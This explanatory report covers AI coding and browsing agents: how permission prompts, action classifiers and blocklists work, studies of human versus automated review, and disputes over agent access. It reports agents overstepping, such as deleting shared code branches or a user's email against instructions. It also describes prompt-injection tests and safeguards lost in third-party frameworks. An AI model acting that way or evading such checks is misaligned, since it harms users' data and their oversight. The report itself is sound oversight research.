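4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user starts getting prompts again.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't change its decision. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode should block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their laptop.

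A user can also set limits in conversation. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier should block any attempt to upload code. But the instruction can get lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen.

### How users stop the asking

Users can turn off prompts for one kind of command at a time by clicking "don't ask again" or writing an "allow" rule. They can also start Claude Code in a mode that bypasses nearly all prompts, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated environments. In that mode, a prompt still appears before the program deletes something like the user's whole home folder. By late November, a setting whose name includes the words "even more dangerously skip permissions" let users turn off that prompt too.

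Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had either bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written an "allow" rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, such as Python, and so in practice allowed almost anything.

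OpenAI noticed the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One had pre-approved a command that started another copy of Codex without any permission prompts.

People approved nearly all of the permission prompts they still received. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026, and the rate had risen to 97% by August. These figures come from the company's study of its own product.

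A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 out of 100 proposed actions are harmless, a careful reviewer should approve those 97. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it checks, and OpenAI presents this as a sign that the reviewer works. The rise in people's approval rate from 93% to 97% could mean that they became less attentive or that newer models proposed fewer bad actions.

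Anthropic's better evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. However, people reject plans for many reasons, such as disliking the design. Plans are also written in plain language and arrive once per task, while a user may be asked to approve forty shell commands in an afternoon.

### One dangerous command per session

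To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

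The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time. After 50 or more prompts, that fell to about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in this table are calculated from these by subtraction.

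| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6%, and missed the other 110. Human review would add six commands to those the classifier stops on its own. That is about one for every 175 sessions, and people would have to answer every prompt in those 175 sessions to catch that one.

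The testers also did worse on the commands the classifier missed. They caught six of those 116, compared with about 16 expected at their overall rate. Some harmful commands were probably hard for both to detect, which makes a person a poor backup for the classifier, at least under these conditions.

### How far the result applies to real work

The gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too wide to be chance in a sample this large. But Anthropic ran the study on its own product, and it had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts, since it advertises that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Anthropic doesn't report how many different dangerous commands it used. If it showed the same few to hundreds of testers, the classifier's 89% depends heavily on which ones it picked.

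The testers risked nothing, because the code wasn't theirs and a mistake would not have deleted any of their files. A programmer working on a company's live database might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated often try harder than usual, so the bias could be in either direction.

The drop over a session may also be partly due to which testers reached the later prompts. Testers who click "approve" without reading get through more prompts, so they may be a larger share of those who had already answered 50. Anthropic could rule this out by placing the command at random points and comparing testers who work at the same speed.

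Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether every user catches about one dangerous command in seven, or whether one user in seven reads everything and catches nearly all of them while the rest catch none. In the second case, manual prompts would protect some users well, but the average would hide this.

The August study also doesn't report false alarms. A reviewer who refuses every command catches all the dangerous ones but also blocks all the useful work. The classifier had blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in an earlier test, so its score doesn't come from refusing everything. The study gives no comparable figure for the testers.

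### Actions the user never agreed to

In March, Anthropic had tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee asked for. The classifier missed about nine of them, or 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%, so this result is consistent with the 11% it missed in August.

Part of the miss rate comes from making the system more convenient by blocking fewer harmless actions. A quick first check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. Anthropic added a slower check of whatever the first one flagged, which cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but let more overreaching actions through.

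In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Users should be better than the classifier at judging whether they agreed, because they know what they meant. The testers in the August study had little chance to use this advantage, because someone else had chosen their tasks and the clearly dangerous commands would have been dangerous in any task.

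The 52 cases also suggest that people can usefully review their own work. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so employees stopped at least some of the actions at the prompt. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the nine misses were among those employees stopped, so the cases don't show how often people catch such actions. But they are a good reason not to treat six in 1,053 as a measure of how useful human review is everywhere.

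Anthropic wrote in March that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. In August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to ordinary use, but people choose their own mode, and they may choose manual approval for riskier work. A model also graded the harm, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions were flagged in each mode. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, that alone would lower its percentage.

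Anthropic asked outside firms to test the classifier against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs tried prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. The success rate was only 0.09% when the same models ran without the classifier, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

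### Studies from outside the companies

Independent research also suggests that people approve actions without reading them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who had heard of agent accidents had 2.76 times the odds of approving without close review as those who had not, after adjusting for how much they used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could injure people reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did. These results are self-reported, and the developers may have understated how often they approve actions without reading them.

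*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do (some reports had both problems). For instance, a prompt to run a program called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the program does. The collection includes only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often prompts prevented damage.

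*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with each request and finds that approval fatigue can make asking about everything less safe than asking about some things. This result was calculated, not tested on people, but it is consistent with the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent as it handled everyday tasks. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Some participants decided whether to approve each action themselves, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance.

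The people who wrote rules did worst. They blocked about 40% of the agent's overreaching actions, letting 148 of 245 through. The people who approved each action blocked 20.1 percentage points more, and the automated reviewer blocked 14.5 points more. If these published figures are simple differences between blocking rates, the other two rates were about 60% and 54%. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they then approved most of what the agent asked for.

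The difference between 60% and 54% could be due to chance, but 60% is more than four times the rate for Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, which described each action in words they could follow. They had just practised judging similar actions, and more than a third of the actions they saw deserved a refusal. Someone working with a coding agent such as Claude Code gets far more prompts, many of them hard to read and almost all for harmless actions. People seem able to review an agent's actions when the prompts are few and clear.

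Yan's automated reviewer was not Anthropic's, and no outside test seems to have compared Anthropic's classifier with people. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) includes auto mode in a comparison of approval systems, but it used an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese open-weight model as the agent. It therefore tests Anthropic's rules and instructions without the model that normally applies them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026) found no earlier study of how developers decide on individual permission requests during real work.

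### The change of default

Claude Code's auto mode went from an optional preview to the default setting in about six months. The dates come from Anthropic's announcements, including *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and from the Claude Code changelog.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Auto mode launches as an option for Team customers |
| 10 July | Every Claude Code user can choose it |
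| 14 August | New Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in it |
| 25 September | Interactive sessions through other cloud providers start in it |
| 28 September | Interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in it on every plan, including Enterprise |
| Late October | Anthropic begins making it the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans |

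The default applies only if nobody has chosen another mode. Users can switch back to Manual mode with a keystroke, and a company's administrators can set a different default or forbid auto mode. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law still start in Manual mode, and so do automated runs with nobody present. In those runs, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the programmer has arranged for it in advance.

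In Claude Code, Enterprise customers kept manual prompts about six weeks longer than others did. For the other Claude apps, Anthropic promised in October to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default. Whether it had done so by December is unconfirmed.

Auto mode, the new default, also encourages Claude to keep working without asking for clarification, unless the user's instructions call for questions. This conflicts with Claude's training to pause when a request is ambiguous. Asking "which branches do you mean?" would have prevented the accident in the incident log before the classifier had to block anything.

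### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar system, Auto-review, in April 2026. The main agent works in its sandbox, and when it requests an action outside the sandbox, a separate agent approves or denies the request. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the main agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. In manual mode, all 720 requests would have interrupted somebody.

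The reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. Anthropic's classifier scored a similar 89%, but on a different test. In the Trajectory Labs tests, prompt injection worked against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer can be misled and that it isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

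Codex users had to turn on Auto-review themselves. *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026) reports that in May, permission prompts still went to the user by default. Any later change to that default is unconfirmed. According to OpenAI, requests to let Codex control an app on the user's computer went to the user even when Auto-review was on.

### What became of the limit

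In Claude Code, a model, rather than the user, now checks most risky actions by default before they run. Human approval remains as an option, as a fallback after repeated blocks, and for a few drastic deletions. In Codex, human approval was still the default in May.

The new check is probably stronger than the old one for most users, because a quarter of interactive sessions had no prompts before and many other users approved whatever appeared. People who read every command may have lost some protection if they accepted the new default without noticing. Users who want to remove the limit can still do so by turning on the mode that bypasses prompts, unless an administrator has blocked it.

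Anthropic could learn whether the change made ordinary work safer by randomly assigning the starting mode for new customers who agree to take part. Human graders who don't know which mode was on would count serious unwanted actions per thousand sessions in each group, including sessions that Anthropic's safety systems never flagged. Customers who start in Manual and later turn prompts off should stay in the Manual group, because a manual default can itself lead people to turn prompts off. A third group could use the classifier but also answer a prompt before any irreversible action, which would test whether people read prompts more carefully when they see few of them.

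Customers could also agree to receive occasional harmless test prompts in their own projects over several months. Several tests per person would show whether a minority of customers review prompts carefully, and how many dangerous commands they catch that the classifier misses. If they catch many, Anthropic would have good reason to recommend Manual mode to them, even if auto mode is the better default for everyone else.

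## Sites and tasks closed to browsing agents

Anthropic forbids Claude in Chrome, its browser agent, from buying anything, even when the user has turned off every permission prompt. It also blocks the agent from whole categories of sites. OpenAI publishes fewer bans for its agent and relies more on the user to watch it. Website owners also set limits. Amazon has been trying in court since November 2025 to keep an agent from Perplexity, a smaller company, off its site.

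### How a developer closes a site or a task

The simplest method is a blocklist. Before the agent opens an address, the software around the model checks whether the site belongs to a forbidden category. Anthropic blocks adult sites and known sources of pirated content, but concedes in *Use Claude in Chrome safely* that it has probably missed some. An employer can add sites to the list or use an allowlist, which blocks everything except approved sites. An allowlist is much stronger because it also blocks new or obscure sites that a blocklist might miss.

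A blocklist can't separate harmless tasks from harmful ones on the same site, so developers also train models to refuse particular tasks, such as bypassing a captcha (a puzzle meant to prove that a visitor is human). This training also works on sites that aren't on the blocklist, but only if the model recognises the task.

Two other methods depend on the user. With a required confirmation, the agent must ask permission before one kind of action, such as a purchase. In a watch mode, the agent pauses on a sensitive site whenever the user looks away. Neither gives much protection to people who approve things without reading them. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that its main defence seemed to be "expecting the user to carefully watch what agent mode is doing".

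In OpenAI's logged-out mode, the agent doesn't use the browser's existing cookies, the small files that let websites remember who is logged in, and it isn't logged in anywhere unless the user specifically approves. A malicious page might still mislead the agent, but it couldn't use the agent to read the user's email. However, many useful tasks need a login.

### The rules of four agents

The table compares Claude in Chrome with ChatGPT's agent, Gemini in Google's Chrome browser, and Perplexity's Comet browser. Anthropic's rules date from August to November 2026. OpenAI's rules come from its documents *ChatGPT agent* and *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, except the email rule, which dates from the agent's launch in July 2025. Google described its rules in December 2025 and may have changed them since.

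| | Claude in Chrome | ChatGPT's agent | Gemini in Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking sites | Asks first | Pauses unless the user watches (Atlas) | Asks first | Unconfirmed |
| Purchases | Forbidden | Asks first | Asks first, or leaves the last step to the user | Places orders for users |
| Email | May not permanently delete messages | User had to watch it send email | Asks before sending messages | Unconfirmed |
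| Adult sites | Blocked | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Downloads | Asks first; forbidden from untrusted sources | Impossible in Atlas | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Anthropic has published the most detailed rules, but they aren't fully consistent. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* forbids purchases in every mode, while the safety page holds users responsible for any purchases Claude makes. The guide also contradicts itself. In its "Skip all approvals" mode, Claude doesn't pause to ask and nothing checks its actions automatically, yet the guide requires explicit permission in every mode before Claude enters sensitive information on a website. If nothing checks the agent's actions in that mode, the ban on purchases probably depends on the model's training alone.

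### What has changed since launch

Anthropic released Claude's browser extension to a small group of testers in August 2025. The extension blocked financial sites and required confirmation for purchases, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Claude-for-Chrome Pilot, Warns of Security Risks*.

| Rule | First published | Latest known | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, financial sites | Blocked (August 2025) | Asks first (November 2026) | Looser |
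| Claude, purchases | Asks first (August 2025) | Forbidden (August 2026) | Tighter |
| Claude, pirated content | Blocked (August 2025) | Blocked (November 2026) | None |
| Atlas, downloads | Impossible (October 2025) | Impossible (June 2026) | None |
| Atlas, financial sites | Pauses unless the user watches (October 2025) | Same (June 2026) | None |

Under Anthropic's current rules, Claude can look up a bank balance but can't move money. This is sensible because a payment is much harder to undo than a look at an account, although a balance is private too. It's unclear when Anthropic opened financial sites to Claude. In early September 2026, its troubleshooting advice still listed banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges as blocked by default. Either Anthropic changed the rule that autumn, or it had forgotten to update the advice.

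Anthropic may have become more willing to open these sites because its agent got better at resisting prompt injection. During the pilot, the company's safeguards cut the success rate of such attacks from 23.6% to 11.2%. It reports a rate below 0.08% for its configuration with Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the attacks probably differed between the pilot and the Opus 4.8 tests, so the figures don't show exactly how much safer the agent became.

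OpenAI's rules for Atlas hardly changed between *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* and the June 2026 help page. In both, the agent can't run code in the browser, install extensions or open other apps on the computer.

### An agent pays an electricity bill

Suppose a user receives an electricity bill by email and asks a browser agent to pay it.

The electricity company's website isn't in a blocked category, so the agent can open it. In manual mode, Claude first presents a plan naming the sites it will visit, and it needs further permission to go anywhere else. If the user wants to pay through a bank, Claude asks before opening the bank's site. The agent in Atlas opens the bank's site but pauses unless the user is watching.

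The agent then needs to log in. In OpenAI's logged-out mode it can't do so until the user approves. Claude can work with 1Password, a password manager that fills in the login without showing the password to the model.

The email may be a fake bill sent by a criminal. Anthropic forbids Claude to carry out instructions it finds in emails or on web pages, so an instruction to pay a different account shouldn't count as the user's request. This rule is difficult to apply because a genuine bill also contains instructions, such as how much to pay and to which account, and the user wants the agent to follow those.

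Claude has to stop at the payment page and let the user enter the card details and pay. ChatGPT's agent can fill in the form and ask for confirmation, but at launch OpenAI had trained it to refuse bank transfers, so it might pay a bill by card but refuse to pay it by transfer.

Finally, the user wants a receipt. Claude asks before it downloads the file, and the agent in Atlas can't download it at all.

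### Robots.txt and limits set by websites

The electricity company could also block the agent from its website. A website's own limits apply whichever developer built the agent, so switching products doesn't automatically remove them, but the site can enforce them only if it recognises the agent.

The oldest such limit is robots.txt, a text file that lists which of a website's pages automated programs may fetch. Search engines normally read it before they copy a site. Compliance is voluntary, and the file can't block anything by itself.

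Website owners wrote robots.txt files mainly for crawlers, programs that visit many pages on their own schedule. A shopping agent visits pages because a person asked it to. Its developer can therefore argue that it is a kind of browser, and browsers don't consult robots.txt. Perplexity makes a similar argument about websites' power over agents in general. In a statement quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), it wrote, "Your user agent works for you, not for Perplexity, and certainly not for Amazon." The term "user agent" usually means software that acts for a person on the web, including an ordinary browser.

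The argument is reasonable for an agent that buys one item from one shop, but weaker for one that checks fifty shops every hour, because that agent loads far more pages than the person would have and starts to resemble a crawler.

A website's server can impose a firmer limit by rejecting the agent's requests. Browsers send a label called a user-agent string with each request, and the server can reject requests with unwanted labels. This fails if the agent uses the same label as an ordinary browser. The site then has to look for other signs of automation, such as unusual clicking patterns, and may block some human customers by mistake.

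Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, on 20 September 2026. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users who sent Muse to the shop saw a popup warning that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's conditions of use. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon complained that the agent didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details, while Meta maintains that Muse can't see passwords. If Amazon is right that Muse didn't identify itself, a large site can evidently detect some agents without their developer's help, though a small shop may not be able to.

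### Amazon against Perplexity

Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store. *Tool or Intruder* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's agent, the Assistant. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer demanded that Perplexity stop "covertly" entering Amazon's websites (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued four days later.

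Amazon's case against Perplexity relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and thereby caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to stop using Comet's agent to shop on Amazon while the case continued (Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026)). Perplexity appealed, and the order was on hold by early April (Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026)).

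On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the court reasoned that to "access" a computer means to enter it, and that the law punishes a person who does so. The Assistant is a tool, not a person. Comet runs on the user's own machine, so the user enters Amazon's computers with the tool's help. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends the Assistant instructions, but the judges didn't think this alone amounted to entering Amazon's computers.

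The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary users into criminals. They found little evidence of serious harm to Amazon. They reasoned that if an agent makes shopping worse, customers will blame the agent they chose.

The ruling doesn't give agents a general right to enter websites. The court said, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Eric Goldman, who runs the blog that published McCarthy's piece, points out that this may leave Perplexity's users exposed to claims from Amazon. He also expects courts to look more closely at how much an agent's developer does for the user, since a developer that does enough may count as the one entering the site.

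Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from the company's own servers contradicted.

Perplexity asked the trial judge to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the lawsuit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to continue (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). At this stage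 a judge decides only whether the claims could succeed if Amazon's allegations are true, so no court has yet found that Perplexity broke the law. The appeals ruling depended on Comet running on the user's machine, and the remaining claims may depend on whether the mobile version works differently.

Both companies have money at stake. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity replied that Amazon objects because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. Amazon's comparison supports requiring agents to identify themselves. It is a less convincing reason to let a shop turn away a customer's chosen software, because a delivery app resells the restaurant's food, while Comet helps customers use their own accounts.

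Anthropic avoids taking a side by making its users responsible for following websites' terms, including any restrictions on automated access, though few users are likely to read those terms before sending an agent to an online shop.

### Testing whether the lists hold

There seems to be no published outside audit of whether browsing agents obey their developers' lists. Anthropic's figure of 0.08% measures how often hidden instructions succeed, not how often Claude opens a forbidden site or buys something when its own user asks. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 agents, compares what developers document and doesn't test compliance. It found that developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents.

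Blocklists and task bans need different tests. A blocklist contains real addresses, so testing it with a dummy site would reveal little. Testers could take a random sample of adult and pirate sites from an independent catalogue and count how many the agent opens, with separate totals for popular sites, obscure ones and recent copies of blocked sites. They should also try harmless sites on similar subjects, such as sexual health advice, to see how many the list blocks by mistake.

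To test purchases, transfers and downloads, testers could build a dummy shop, bank and email account, then request each forbidden action directly, as a small step in a longer job, and finally through instructions hidden on a page. They would repeat this in every permission mode, particularly "Skip all approvals", where Anthropic's rules conflict. If an agent broke no rule in 300 independent attempts of one kind, testers could be about 95% confident that it breaks a rule in fewer than 1% of such attempts. After 30 attempts without a violation, they could only be that confident of a rate below about 10%, which is too high for an agent that can reach a bank account.

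## Third-party agents and the limits they drop

Claude in Chrome won't open adult or pirate sites because the agent has a blocklist. The list isn't part of the model, so a programmer can connect the same Claude model to an outside agent that doesn't have one. One such agent is OpenClaw, which is open source, runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that works with many companies' models, and browser-use is a code library that lets a model click and type in a web browser. If the prediction about swapping the product is right, a Claude model in any of these frameworks should keep its trained refusals and the checks on Anthropic's servers but lose Anthropic's prompts, sandbox and blocklist.

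### One model in two kinds of agent

The table compares Anthropic's agents with outside frameworks that use Claude through the API. The frameworks' defaults come from their documentation in early 2026 and may have changed since.

| Limit | Anthropic's own agents | Outside frameworks | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Apply | Apply, though the framework gives the model different instructions | Remain |
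| Server-side classifiers | Apply | Should apply, unless Anthropic runs some only for its own apps | Remain |
| Account rules | Subscription or API key | API key; developers may not build in a subscription login | Remain |
| Rate limits | Allowances over hours and weeks | Caps per minute, and a charge for every token | Remain in another form |
| Permission prompts | Claude Code uses an action classifier by default | OpenCode allowed most actions without asking, but asked before leaving the project folder | Depend on the framework |
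| Sandbox | Claude Code includes one | OpenClaw's was optional and off by default; OpenCode had none | Depends on the framework |
| Blocklist | Claude in Chrome blocks some categories of site | browser-use opened any site unless the programmer listed the allowed ones | Depends on the framework |

The prediction mostly holds, but different products sometimes use the same scaffold. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* lets other companies install Claude Code in their products if they leave it unmodified and each user signs in with their own account or key. The code editor Zed can also run Claude Code inside its window, so a programmer working there can still be using Anthropic's scaffold.

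Switching products can also add a limit. Since 20 November, individual members of OpenAI's Daybreak Blue have had fewer refusals in Codex, but the usual refusals when they use their own scaffold. OpenAI's servers evidently treat the same person differently depending on which product sends the request.

How much protection a user loses also depends on the model. In the Trajectory Labs tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was much safer from prompt injection with Codex's automated reviewer, so someone who runs it in an outside framework without a similar reviewer would probably lose most of that protection. Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks even without Anthropic's classifier, so their users should lose much less.

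### Usage and documented harm

Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, announced in January 2026 that the project had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use. When Anthropic changed its subscription rules in April, The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) put the number of users facing higher costs in the thousands. That count leaves out people who already paid for the API or used another company's model.

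The best-known accident happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she described how OpenClaw started deleting her email although she had told it to ask first. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. By her account, the agent lost her instruction when it condensed a long conversation. Anthropic warns of the same weakness in Claude Code, but some of its products ask the user to confirm deletions through a prompt that doesn't depend on the model's memory.

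The same month, the security firm Koi Security examined 2,857 add-ons in OpenClaw's public library and found that 341 were malicious. That figure doesn't measure how many users were harmed. A model's refusals offer little protection against such add-ons, since an add-on can contain ordinary malware that runs on the user's machine.

These cases show that people have lost data and that criminals have targeted the framework, but they don't show whether OpenClaw is more dangerous per hour of use than Claude Code, which has also had accidents. Nobody outside the companies can make that comparison, because they don't know how many hours people spend on either.

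### Anthropic's rules on subscription logins

A Claude subscription costs a fixed amount each month, while the API charges for every token. An agent that works all day can use far more than the subscription price covers, so many people preferred to run third-party agents on a subscription. They did this with an OAuth token, a credential that a program receives when its user logs in.

In early 2026 Anthropic's servers began rejecting some of these tokens when they came from outside tools. According to the newsletter Engineer's Codex, Anthropic then changed its documentation to ban the use of subscription tokens in any other product, but said after an outcry that nothing was changing. OpenCode removed its built-in Claude login in March.

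On 4 April, Anthropic stopped letting Pro and Max subscribers use their plans' ordinary allowance for outside agent frameworks, starting with OpenClaw, because of the strain it said this put on its computing capacity. The Next Web reported that some users faced costs up to 50 times higher, and that OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. But VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* notes that Claude never stopped working in OpenClaw. Users could still pay for the API or buy extra usage on top of their plan.

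In May, Anthropic announced a compromise that would start on 15 June. Each plan would include a separate monthly credit for outside agents and for programs built with Anthropic's Agent SDK. Zed gave the amounts as $20 for Pro and $100 or $200 for the two Max plans. Usage would count against the credit at API prices, and unused credit would expire. The credit would even have applied to Claude Code when someone ran it inside Zed, although Anthropic made the scaffold.

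*Anthropic Hits Pause on Claude Agent SDK Billing Change for Now* reports that Anthropic paused the billing change on the day it was due to begin and didn't say when a revised version might follow. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) told customers that the Agent SDK and third-party apps still drew on their subscription limits. It is unclear whether this included OpenClaw, which had lost the right to draw on those limits in April. On 7 October Anthropic added monthly API credits to the Max, Ultra and Team plans, which gave those subscribers another way to pay for a third-party agent.

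The rules in force in November were clearer about developers than about users. Anthropic forbids third-party developers from offering a Claude login in their own apps, sending requests through a customer's Free, Pro, Max or Ultra plan, or storing the customer's login details. It says developers should use API keys instead, and it reserves the right to enforce this without warning.

These restrictions are server-side limits, and they have worked well enough to make OpenCode change its software. They control how a customer pays and logs in. Someone with an API key can still run Claude in a framework with no sandbox or permission prompts, so the restrictions make risky use more expensive but not safer.

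### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a popular code editor that lets programmers choose among several companies' models. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, finished buying it for $60 billion on 14 August 2026. SpaceX already owned xAI, which competes with OpenAI.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI intended to end its contract with Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership, and OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided for. It would not give Cursor any future models in the meantime. Cursor could choose an earlier shutoff date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026).

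OpenAI's main reason was that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes Thibault Sottiaux, an OpenAI executive, as saying, "It boils down to trust." OpenAI said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation. OpenAI also cited "a new level of accountability" for how customers used Astra, which it hadn't yet released.

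Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, replied that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic and that the two companies were talking. He wrote that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business", in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026).

The cutoff would have removed OpenAI's models from Cursor's own menu, but programmers could still have used supported models there with their own API keys, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). International Business Times reports that they could also have reached the models through Microsoft Azure or Amazon Bedrock. Those users would have kept Cursor's prompts and settings, and Cursor's software would still have handled the model's replies. The cutoff therefore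 looks better suited to ending a business relationship than to keeping OpenAI's outputs away from SpaceX, although billing each programmer separately might have made large-scale copying easier to notice.

On 12 November OpenAI extended the access without naming a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra.

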